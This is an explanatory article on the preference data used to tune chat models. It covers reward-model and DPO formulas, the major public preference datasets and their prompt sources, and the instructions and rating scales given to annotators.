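# What preference data for chat models contains, and what it leaves out

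## What a preference record is and how training uses it

Preference data are records in which a person or an AI model has compared answers to the same message and marked one as better. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude use them late in training to shift a model towards answers that people like. The method became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT and said it had trained the model this way. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models trained this way since.

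Here is an invented example of a record. A user writes, "My laptop's disk is almost full. How do I get rid of old files I don't need?" Answer A reads, "Start with the Downloads folder. Sort it by date, look through anything older than a year, and move what you don't need to the bin. Wait a week before you empty the bin, in case you want something back." Answer B reads, "Delete everything in Downloads and empty the bin. If that isn't enough, buy a bigger disk." The label marks A as better.

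A preference record contains only a prompt, two candidate answers and a label, with no reason for the choice. Some laboratories also ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of several points, but Lambert notes that developers have usually reduced this rating to a plain winner before training on it.

The annotator is the person who makes the comparison, and may be a paid contractor, a study participant or a user of a public website. An AI judge is a language model that makes the comparison by following written criteria. With enough records, a developer can train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then tune the chat model to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and tunes the chat model directly on the records.

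### Where preference tuning falls in training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. A model at this stage has knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave one the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a list of dates and fragments of web-page metadata.

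The model next trains on demonstrations, which are example messages with good answers, and learns to reproduce the answers token by token. Preference tuning usually follows, and it works on whole answers. A demonstration gives the model one text to imitate, whereas a preference record also contains a text to move away from. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

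*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training method that ChatGPT later followed with small changes. Training the paper's model, InstructGPT, took a team of about 40 contractors. It used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, comparisons for 33,000, and another 31,000 prompts without human labels for reinforcement learning. Two years later, the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 on about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

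Developers have since followed this order less strictly. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 heavily on checkable reasoning problems near the start, and brought back preference-based reward models only in a final, mixed round. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that developers who train models for reasoning or for agent work, in which a model carries out tasks with software, often skip preference tuning. They train an existing instruction-tuned model directly on tasks that a program can grade, though the maker of that model may well have already tuned it on preferences.

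### From labels to scores

A label compares two answers, but reinforcement learning needs a number for one answer at a time. To get it, Ouyang and colleagues took their demonstration-trained model, removed its final layer and trained what was left to read a prompt with an answer and put out a single number. Call this number r(A) for answer A and r(B) for answer B. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical formula for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the labels:

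P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. The training loss for a record in which A won is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose the reward model gives the careful answer about the laptop (A) a score of 1.2 and the curt one (B) 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, which is the probability the model assigns to the annotator choosing A. The loss is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen B, the model would have assigned that choice a probability of only 0.31, and the loss would have been 1.17. Training lowers the average loss over all records. Here it raises A's score and lowers B's, in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. A pair that the model already orders correctly and with confidence therefore has almost no influence on it.

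Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would produce the same probability and the same loss, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing on its own. (Ouyang and colleagues shift the whole scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations average zero.)

The formula also makes the gap between two answers' scores depend on how consistently annotators agree. If 69 of every 100 annotators prefer A, training settles on a gap of about 0.8. If nearly all of them prefer A for a minor reason, the gap is much larger. A small flaw that everybody notices can therefore lower an answer's score more than a serious flaw that annotators disagree about. A single score per answer also can't represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), which majority choices sometimes produce. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems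 fair.

A single ranking can yield many preference records. Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor between four and nine answers to one prompt and asked for a ranking. Four ranked answers yield six pairwise records, and nine yield 36. These records overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they switched to processing all pairs from one prompt together.

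Once the reward model exists, the annotators can go home. The chat model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the model before tuning, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it saw in training, and without a penalty the chat model could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

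### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that this penalised objective has an exact solution. Write q(A) for the probability that the starting model gives to answer A, and p(A) for the probability under the best possible tuned model. Then p(A) equals q(A) · e^(r(A)/β), divided by a constant Z that depends on the prompt alone. Solving for the reward gives

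r(A) = β log(p(A)/q(A)) + β log Z

and the same holds for B with the same Z. Substituting both into the Bradley-Terry formula makes Z cancel:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(p(A)/q(A)) − β log(p(B)/q(B)))

Two log-probability ratios replace the scores in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since tuning began. A developer can therefore lower the loss by adjusting the chat model directly, without a reward model or newly generated answers.

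Suppose β is 0.1, and tuning has made A about 20 times as likely as before (a log ratio of 3) and B about 1/150 as likely (a log ratio of −5). The difference between the log ratios is 8, and multiplying by β gives 0.8, so the probability is 0.69 and the loss 0.37, as in the earlier example.

The loss is the same, though, if A has become about seven times *less* likely and B about 22,000 times less likely, because −2 and −10 are also 8 apart. Lambert describes it as a known weakness of DPO that it often widens the gap between the two answers while making both less likely. The lost probability must go to other answers, and some researchers suspect that it goes to behaviour that appears nowhere in the dataset. Nobody has established how much this matters in practice. Lambert finds that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but still recommends that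 most practitioners start with it, because it is simple and the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

### Three factors in a dataset

If the data matter more than the algorithm, it helps to know what determines them. The probability that a given record turns up in a dataset is a product of three factors:

P(prompt) × P(pair of answers, given the prompt) × P(label, given the prompt and the pair)

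The laptop record exists partly because somebody wrote that question. A dataset built from requests for poems and travel tips would contain nothing about files. The record also depends on which two answers were compared. If both had recommended the bin, the annotator could not have favoured the answer that lets the user change their mind. The label also depends on who judges and by what criteria. An annotator told to reward brevity might have picked B.

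Each factor can change independently of the others. Lambert reports, for example, that the most popular public datasets for DPO now take their labels from AI judges, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In the preference data for two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the winning answers come from a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the losing answers come from a version with 0.6 billion. Any difference between the large model's writing and the small one's can then be mistaken for a preference.

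*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) proposes two terms for auditing existing datasets. A *measurable preference* is a difference that appears between the answers in a dataset's pairs, so that labels could show which side annotators favour. An *expressed preference* is a difference that predicts which answer annotators choose. The prompts and pairs determine which preferences are measurable, and the labels then determine which of those are expressed.

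Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of two parts, w × politeness and v × accuracy, where w and v are weights that training has to find. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the politeness part cancels out of r(A) − r(B), so the loss is the same whether w is large, zero or negative. Collecting more of these labels, or using more careful annotators, would not show whether politeness is good. The tuned model may still be polite, but its politeness will come from pretraining or the demonstrations.

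Suppose that in 1,000 pairs one answer is polite and the other curt, with no other systematic difference. If the polite answer wins 700 times, the dataset shows a preference for politeness, and if it wins about 500 times, the annotators as a group do not seem to care. But politeness can predict which answer wins without being the cause. If the polite answers are also longer, the 700 wins may reflect a preference for length, and a reward model trained on those pairs cannot distinguish the two preferences.

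### Answering and acting

Both answers in the laptop record only give advice, and the user decides whether to delete any files. Suppose instead that the assistant has access to the laptop and the user writes, "Clear out the old files I don't need."

The assistant might first run a command that lists the Downloads folder by date. After reading the list, it opens a few files with unclear names, runs another command that deletes 200 files, and tells the user it has freed 30 gigabytes. Each command is a *tool call*, a structured command that a model uses to run a program, query a database or change something outside the conversation. The *environment* is whatever the tool calls act on and return results from, which is the file system in this example but could be a website or a company's records. The whole sequence of messages, tool calls and returned results, from the request to the final report,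 is a *trajectory*.

A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. The number of turns in a dataset is a poor guide to how many actions it contains. The request for advice and the clean-up each take one turn, but the clean-up contains half a dozen actions. A conversation about disk space could run to twenty turns with no actions.

In reinforcement learning, the probability of a trajectory is the probability of the starting situation multiplied by the probability of each action the model takes and each change the environment makes in return. Standard RLHF reduces the trajectory to a single step, although early work on the method compared stretches of play in Atari games. In the set-up of Ouyang and colleagues, the model writes one response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The response has no effect on the next prompt, which comes from a fixed collection.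 Lambert adds that developers can treat a conversation of several turns as a longer episode, though the single step remains the usual form.

The formulas allow a preference record to compare actions. A and B could be two trajectories that begin with the same request, one in which the assistant shows the user a list before deleting anything and one in which it deletes first. The difference between asking and not asking would then be measurable, but it isn't in the invented record, where both answers are only text. A dataset's *coverage* is the range of situations and behaviours on which it contains judgements. The laptop record adds cautious *advice* about deletion to that range, but not deletion itself. A model tuned on thousands of records like it might turn out to be careful with other people's files, but the dataset would contain no judgements of that behaviour.

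## The prompts, dialogues and pairs of answers that annotators see

A preference dataset covers only the subjects of its prompts. Developers have taken prompts from their own annotators, the public, internet forums and language models, and each source favours certain subjects.

### Who writes the prompts

Anthropic built HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") in 2022. Workers on crowdsourcing sites typed a message to a model, read two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from there. For the larger part of the dataset, they asked for help or advice, or gave the model a task. For the rest, they tried to provoke harmful replies. Anthropic wanted tasks to be as intuitive and familiar as possible, because it expected human judgement to be most useful where people have strong intuitions that they can't easily turn into rules. The helpfulness prompts are mostly short, averaging 17.7 tokens,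 or roughly a dozen words. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a paper on collecting more varied preferences, counts only 115 annotators, and early in the project about 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data.

Meta also had annotators write the prompts for Llama 2, on a much larger scale. They made 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, starting with simple requests and moving on to harder ones. The prompts still averaged only 31.4 tokens, probably partly because annotators had to invent requests and had no real problem to describe, such as a broken program or an overdue tax return.

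For two research datasets, annotators were asked to write about their values. PRISM, from 2024, contains conversations from 1,500 participants, with samples from Britain and the United States balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Its instructions invited people to talk about something important to them, such as work, religion, family or politics. Community Alignment, the dataset that accompanies *Cultivating Pluralism*, reused that wording in 2025 with 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM and none in HH-RLHF. About 62,000 of its 90,000 conversations open with a prompt from a fixed list, so that many people judge answers to the same message. At least ten annotators responded to each of 2,582 prompts.

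On Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023, anyone can type a message on a subject of their choice, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site's operators released about 33,000 of these comparisons in 2023 and about 140,000 in 2025. A separate 2025 collection, Search Arena, covers models that search the web before they answer. But people who visit a site for comparing chatbots aren't representative of chatbot users, and the questions they make up to test a model may differ from the ones they need answered. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which measured how often annotators prefer agreeable answers, reports that the Arena and HH-RLHF data it graded are effectively English.

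Logs of ordinary chatbot use avoid made-up questions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) draws on WildChat, which contains a million conversations up to April 2024, and on ShareGPT, which contains some 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered up to April 2023. Coding makes up 22% of the dataset, languages other than English 20%, and science, engineering and mathematics 12%. Python has the largest share of the coding part, at 38%, and Chinese has the largest share of the non-English part, at 30%.

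The annotators who judge these answers did not ask the questions, so they have to guess what the user wanted. Logged prompts also reflect what users expected of models at the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the ShareGPT prompts are easier because users in early 2023 did not expect much of the models. Few of those users would have thought to ask a chatbot to tidy their disk. Some logged prompts are also not worth using. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which suggests in a footnote that anyone who had read WildChat for a month would limit its use, capped it at 35% of the preference prompts for its Olmo 3 Instruct model.

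Forum posts supply many comparisons cheaply. The question serves as the prompt, two people's answers form the pair, and readers' votes decide the label. Meta's list of the public data available for Llama 2 includes 1,038,480 comparisons from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 74,882 from Stanford Human Preferences, which uses Reddit. The Stack Exchange prompts average 200 tokens, more than ten times the length of those in HH-RLHF's helpfulness part, perhaps because people who want help from strangers have to describe the problem fully. They tend to be about subjects that a stranger can handle from a written description, above all software. Every record is a single question with its answers and no follow-up messages. Anthropic trained its reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on its own data.

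Community Alignment used a language model, Llama 3.3, to write its fixed list of prompts. The researchers gave the model a topic and asked for specific requests that a user might make. They told it to avoid physical and mental health, politics, misinformation, hate speech, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Some of the first drafts were too generic, so for professional writing they asked for details of the user's employer and gave a chain of luxury hair salons as an example. The resulting 1,146 prompts cover writing, general knowledge, recommendations, life advice, planning and curiosity about AI. Because of the exclusions, a question about a symptom or an election can enter the dataset only through the prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

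Ai2's Tülu 3 combines chat logs and older datasets with prompts that a model wrote while imagining a particular kind of person, including mathematics problems and programming tasks. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a report on models for Hebrew, puts the preference mixture for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at close to 300,000 pairs. (Lambert's rounder figure of a million presumably counts more than this one mixture.)

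Ai2 assembled its next set, Dolci Think DPO, in much the same way for Olmo 3. About 20% of the set's 200,000 prompts come from WildChat, 12% are about coding, 11% about science and 10% about mathematics. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model from September 2026, with public weights and training data. The model's developers used the version of Dolci that Ai2 had made for the smaller Olmo 3. Because developers can reuse preference data for later models, a model from late 2026 may learn from requests that people typed in 2023.

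### The main datasets compared

The table marks everything from before 2025 as history, although developers still train on some of it. A dash means the developers give no figure. The turn counts are only roughly comparable, because HelpSteer3's refers to the conversation an annotator reads and PRISM's is estimated from the typical participant's 19 comparisons over six conversations.

| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | Source of prompts | Who judges | Average turns | Tool calls |
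|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 (history) | 169,352 | Annotators | 115 crowdworkers | 3.0 | None |
| Llama 2 | 2023 (history) | 1,418,091 | Annotators | Paid annotators | 3.9 | None |
| Chatbot Arena | 2023 (history) and 2025 | 33,000, then about 140,000 | Visitors to the site | The same visitors | 1.2 in the 2023 release | None in the text releases; web searches in Search Arena |
| PRISM | 2024 (history) | 27,172 | Participants | The same 1,500 participants | About 3 | None |
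| Llama 3 | 2024 (history) | – | Annotators | Paid annotators | 3.8 | Some, in a category with 5.89% of comparisons |
| Tülu 3, 70B mixture | 2024 (history) | Close to 300,000 | Chat logs, older datasets, language models | An AI judge (GPT-4o) | – | None |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | 40,476 | ChatGPT users | Over 6,400 annotators, three to five per pair | 3.5 | None |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | 233,319 | Llama 3.3 and annotators | 3,603 annotators | 2.6 | None |
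| Dolci Think DPO (Olmo 3, Instella-MoE) | 2025, reused in 2026 | 200,000 | Chat logs, older datasets, language models | Nobody; the larger model's answer always wins | – | None |

The number of comparisons available to a developer is a poor guide to what it trains on. Meta had about 2.9 million comparisons available for Llama 2. Of these, 1.5 million were public, and 69% of the public ones came from Stack Exchange. Meta trained two reward models on different mixtures of this data. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data. It trained the safety model mainly on its own safety comparisons and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with helpfulness data making up a tenth of the mixture.

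### What Llama 3's annotators compared

Meta published a breakdown of Llama 3's preference data by subject. General English, which includes knowledge questions and precise instructions, accounts for 81.99% of the comparisons. Coding accounts for 6.93%, "reasoning and tools" for 5.89% and multilingual conversations for 5.19%.

At most one in 17 comparisons can therefore involve a tool, and the true share must be smaller because the category also includes reasoning problems. Conversations in this category are also short, averaging 1.6 turns, compared with 3.8 for the whole dataset and 4.1 for general English.

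Long chains of action are unlikely because the texts are short, although the low turn count alone doesn't rule them out. The average reply under "reasoning and tools" has 130 tokens, less than half the overall average of 284. The whole example, including earlier conversation, averages 708 tokens, or around 500 words. That is enough for a calculation or a search with a brief result, but a trajectory in which a model reads several files, edits them and runs the tests would usually be many times longer. The average is consistent with a few such trajectories, but not many. Multiplying each category's share by the length of its replies gives "reasoning and tools" only about 2.7% of the reply text that annotators compared.

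Meta gave tools more weight in Llama 3's demonstrations than in its preference data: "reasoning and tools" makes up 21.19% of the demonstrations and general English 52.66%. The split is sharper for Olmo 3 Instruct, which Ai2 trained on 227,579 demonstrations of tool use. None of the roughly 260,000 prompts in its preference data came from that collection. Both developers taught tool use mainly through demonstrations and used comparisons mostly for other things.

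### How one conversation becomes several records

Llama 3's annotators compared replies at every turn of a conversation, and Meta then split each conversation into one example per turn. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF similarly, getting about four comparisons from a typical conversation.

Suppose an annotator sends three messages about a full laptop disk. The first example contains the opening message and two replies to it. The second contains the opening message, the reply that the annotator picked, the next message and two new replies. The third contains the conversation through the last message, followed by two replies to that message. The reward model takes the whole conversation as input but scores only the reply at the end.

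Splitting the conversation into turns provides the prompt and two answers that the formulas need, but the conversation as a whole never gets a label, so no record shows whether the user ended up with more disk space. Suppose both first replies recommend deleting a folder that the user turns out to need, and at the third turn only one reply apologises graciously. The third record will favour the apology, but the first can only favour one piece of bad advice over the other. The annotator also never sees how the conversation would have continued after the rejected replies.

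The rule for choosing which reply continues a conversation also affects the contexts that annotators see. Anthropic's workers continued from the more helpful reply when they wanted help, and from the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke the model. The first kind of conversation therefore tended to become more helpful and the second more harmful, and Anthropic came to believe that this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

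When Anthropic tuned its chat model, it likewise took a stored conversation and had the model write one more reply. Training on several replies in a row would have required a second model to play the user, and Anthropic left that for later work.

HelpSteer3 labels only the last reply of each conversation. Wang and colleagues took this rule from HelpSteer2, their previous dataset, and the way they built the conversations left little alternative. They wanted no text by ChatGPT in the data, so they kept the users' messages from the logs and replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from other models. The users had already written all their messages, so an annotator who preferred a different reply at the second turn could not have changed what the user wrote at the third. The new replies also may not fit the users' messages. For example, a user who told ChatGPT to be briefer may now seem to be complaining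 about a two-line reply.

In Olmo 3's preference data, the two versions of a conversation also differ only in the last turn. Ai2 explains that if they differed at several points, one version might be better early on and the other better at the end, so it would be unclear which to label as preferred. Comparing two trajectories of 30 tool calls each would raise the same problem.

HelpSteer3 also limits the conversation before the last reply to 2,000 words. That is ample for a chat, but a record of a model working through a large program would rarely fit.

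### Where the two answers come from

The simplest way to get a pair is to generate two answers to the same prompt with one model. The answers differ because the model samples each token partly at random, but they usually share the model's tendencies. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Some of the pairs in HH-RLHF come from a single model. For part of that dataset, Anthropic also generated several candidates at a time, most often 16, and used an earlier reward model to select which to show, so annotators never saw the candidates that scored low.

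Answers differ more when they come from more than one model. For Llama 2, Meta took the two answers from different variants of the model and also varied the temperature. For Llama 3, it used models with different training mixtures, some of them stronger at particular skills such as coding. HelpSteer3 draws on 17 models from several companies and always pairs answers from two different models. PRISM sampled its opening replies from 21 models, but from the second turn on, each participant compared answers only from the model they had preferred at the start.

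*Cultivating Pluralism* reports that even 21 models may offer little choice, because they tend to express the same values. The researchers made three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's opening prompts. They produced the first by repeatedly sampling a single Llama model, took the second from the original answers of PRISM's 21 models, and produced the third by telling the same Llama model to write several answers at once that represent diverse values. The paper calls this last method *negatively correlated sampling*, because an answer of one kind makes similar answers less likely.

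An AI judge then labelled each set according to a chosen value, such as traditional or secular-rational, and the researchers used the labels to steer two Llama models. They measured how often the judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's, so 50% would mean no effect. Most models fine-tuned on repeated samples, whether from one model or 21, stayed fairly close to 50%, while those fine-tuned on the instructed answers won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. Using DPO to steer the larger model towards "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, gave win rates of 58% with samples from one model, 60% with samples from 21 models and 85% with instructed answers.

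The same judge supplied the labels and graded the results, and it agreed with labels written by hand in only 86% of cases for one pair of opposed values and 78% for the other. So the experiment doesn't show how well the steered models would satisfy people who hold those values. The comparison between the three sets is still valid because the same judge graded them all. Repeated sampling had left some preferences barely measurable, in Movva and colleagues' sense of the term, which also limits what an audit of the labels could find.

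Community Alignment applies the method to real annotators. At the first turn, each annotator chooses among four answers. The model writes three of them together, under an instruction to make them differ, and the fourth is an ordinary reply. At later turns, the model writes all four together. It must not open an answer with phrases such as "As a...", which would reveal the perspective behind it. Each choice yields three pairs, which match the chosen answer with each of the others. Because the instruction is to express different *values*, it adds variety mainly in opinions and priorities, and would not lead the model to check a fact in one answer and guess in another.

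Developers can also use an instruction to create one specific difference between the answers in a pair. The Hebrew models in *Dicta-LM 3.0* tended to switch languages when a web search returned a long result in another language. To correct this, the developers inserted a reminder about the language after the search result, sampled an answer, then removed the reminder from the stored pair. These pairs contain the result of a tool call, but they compare the language of the answer that follows, not whether the search was sensible.

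### When both answers are good

Drawing both candidates from the newest models has the drawback that clear preferences become rarer as the models improve. Meta noticed this while collecting the Llama 2 data, for which annotators marked how much better the winning answer was. As the model improved from week to week, they chose "significantly better" less often, and the share of pairs they called "negligibly better" or were unsure about rose sharply.

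A reward model learns little from these close pairs. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model scored the annotator's choice higher in 80.7% of the pairs with a significantly better answer, but in only 54.7% of the closest pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The batches also grew, from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last. The final four batches, collected when annotators found the answers hardest to tell apart, contain 55% of all the comparisons.

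For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators for more complex prompts as the model got better. It trained only on pairs in which annotators rated the preferred answer "better" or "significantly better" than the other, and left out pairs with a smaller difference. Annotators could also edit the preferred answer, which produced a third answer ranked above the original two.

Ai2 encountered the same problem when it built preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct by having an AI judge compare answers from a pool of models. When it replaced the judge and the answer-writing models with newer ones, the results were worse than with the previous dataset. Ai2 suspects that winners and losers hardly differed because nearly all the new answers were good. It then included answers from weak models in every set of candidates and used the worst answer as the loser. With these changes, the new pairs gave clearly better results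 than the old data.

Dolci Think DPO, with its large and small Qwen 3 models, takes this furthest. When Ai2 tested how much the bad answers contribute, a development version of Olmo 3 gained from the contrast between good and bad answers, even though imitating the good ones alone made it worse. The model initially averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Further training to imitate the winning answers lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO with the same answers paired against the weak ones raised it to 72.9.

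This suits Ai2's aim of improving reasoning. But such a small model's answers lose for many reasons at once, mostly because the model is less capable. Few pairs like these offer a choice between two capable answers that differ in how much caution they recommend, the kind of difference that decided the preference in the laptop record.

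## What annotators are told about helpfulness, truthfulness and style

An annotator's choice between two answers to a prompt depends on what counts as better, and developers differ in how much of that they write down. Outsiders seldom see the instructions. *Tulu 3* (2024) notes that most successful tuned models come with little information about their training data. Much of what is public about annotator instructions comes from a few datasets whose developers published theirs between 2022 and 2025.

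### InstructGPT's two orders of priority

Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions given to InstructGPT's contractors, who read a user's request and several answers to it, then judged how helpful, truthful and harmless each answer was.

Annotators are told that a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. It should use clear language, answer the question the user meant to ask, and not assume that "football" means American football. If the request is too confusing, it should ask for clarification. It shouldn't ramble, repeat the question or invent context. For example, if a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the answer shouldn't turn down an invitation on the user's behalf and propose the following weekend, but if the user asks for an email to Socrates, it can make up whatever it needs.

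Under the contractors' instructions, a truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead, and a summary should contain only details from the text it summarises. The contractors also had to watch for questions with a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer explains that she never did. "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer because it leaves the mistake uncorrected. To count as harmless, an answer must not cause injury to people or loss of property.

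When these aims conflict, the instructions tell contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. They should choose the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as loans, therapy, medicine or law. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

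This order applied to the final evaluation, but when the same team labelled the training data, helpfulness to the user came first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that any other order would have required them to decide when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learned to refuse might start refusing innocent requests. The researchers used the stricter order in the evaluation because it reflected what they really cared about.

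Contractors therefore judged the finished model under a different order of priority from the one used to label the reward model's training data. InstructGPT still became more truthful on at least one measure: in tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. An invented detail usually makes a summary less helpful too, so the two aims may not have conflicted often. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a second model on truth-first labels, so the effect of the order is unknown. They also revised the instructions during the project, and the printed definitions come from the evaluation, so the training labels may rest on somewhat different wording.

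Besides the written instructions, contractors received an introduction to the project and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers had chosen them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, with a loose threshold of 75%. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### How Anthropic left "helpful" open

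For HH-RLHF, by contrast, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" largely as they saw fit. The basic instruction was to choose the more helpful and honest answer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a training method rather than define good behaviour, and they hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of close checking.

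Workers got further guidance on a separate page linked from the task. It told them to expect the kind of help they would hope for from a friend or an expert. It said that someone with a personal problem may want empathy, while someone with a practical question wants a concise answer. The assistant should be polite, friendly and suitably humble. The page also told workers not to reward made-up facts, websites and statistics, which were the most common faults.

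One example on this page is a question about the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. An answer that quotes $317 for a particular date is terrible, because the assistant has no access to prices. The assistant gives a good answer if it says it can't search the internet and therefore can't help, and a better one if it adds that such tickets generally cost a few hundred dollars.

In another example, the user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat. A reply that asks the user to describe the pets is friendly but too indirect, since the assistant can help without a description. A reply that claims 70% of owners have this problem and advises feeding the animals side by side is false and overconfident, as is one that tells an anecdote about how the assistant's son Cody handles animals. The best reply recommends slow, supervised introductions, and seeing a vet or trainer if they go badly.

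These examples come close to defining helpfulness, even though Bai and colleagues say they didn't want to define it. Workers may not have followed the examples closely. The researchers told workers in the instructions to check specific claims but did not expect much checking, and they found that workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which can look helpful to someone who doesn't click on them.

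Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on about 320 comparisons. OpenAI's figure is higher, but Anthropic's loose instructions may not be the reason. OpenAI measured agreement among contractors it had screened, while Anthropic chose its workers for the quality of their writing. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the 320 comparisons were not a good sample.

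*Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up paper, explains that Anthropic's workers judged helpfulness and harm separately, so they did not need a rule like OpenAI's for trading one against the other. The researchers who combine the two sets of labels must then decide the trade-off. They can't avoid it altogether, because Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other.

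Who the annotators are matters more when a developer leaves more to their judgment. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes Nvidia's first preference dataset, warns that its labels probably reflect what people in the United States consider helpful, because all its annotators lived there.

### What each form of judgement records

Developers have to choose what form annotators' judgements will take before collecting any labels. The simplest form, a choice between two answers, is quick but does not record how large the difference was or whether either answer was good. Anthropic's workers chose from a row of buttons that showed how strongly they preferred one answer, and were to use the middle buttons if the two were equally helpful or equally unhelpful. Bai and colleagues left out the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated all the others alike, so the data could lose pairs in which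 both answers were excellent or both were terrible.

OpenAI's contractors first gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction, invented information, or expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. They then ranked the answers, and the researchers trained the reward model on the rankings alone. The researchers encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, then dropped the tied pairs before training.

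A graded preference, like those from Llama 2's annotators, also records how much better the preferred answer is. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues use a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Annotators can also mark both answers as invalid, which a plain choice does not allow. HelpSteer3 leaves out any pair that even one annotator marks this way.

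From the three to five scores for each pair, the researchers keep the three closest together, average them and round to the nearest whole number. Scores of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, so the pair counts as a tie and the reward model never trains on it. In a majority vote, the second answer would have won two to one. The grades let the researchers treat such a weak majority as no preference, which is reasonable if slight preferences are mostly noise.

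The same grade may mean different things to different groups of annotators. The general, scientific and coding labels in HelpSteer3, which the contractor Scale AI supplied, cluster around 2 and −2. The multilingual labels, from the company Translated, cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may be easier, so the answers differ less.

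The same Nvidia team had earlier tried separate scores. For Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, annotators scored every answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities:

- helpfulness, which is also the overall rating
- correctness, including whether anything important is missing
- coherence, meaning clarity and consistency
- complexity, from words a child would know to the language of an expert
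- verbosity, from as short as possible to long and wordy

The guidelines describe every score level. An answer gets 3 for correctness if it leaves out a little but contains nothing misleading, and 2 if it mixes correct and incorrect information or makes up a minor detail. The complexity and verbosity scores describe an answer without judging its quality, so a 4 is no better than a 0.

Unlike a comparison, these scores show whether both answers were good or both bad. They also show which qualities differed, and a developer can decide later how much each should count. Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on a public benchmark for reward models. For the reward model they built from Llama 3 70B, these were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The negative weight lowers the total for a wordier answer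 if its other scores are the same, although the annotators didn't have to judge whether wordiness was bad.

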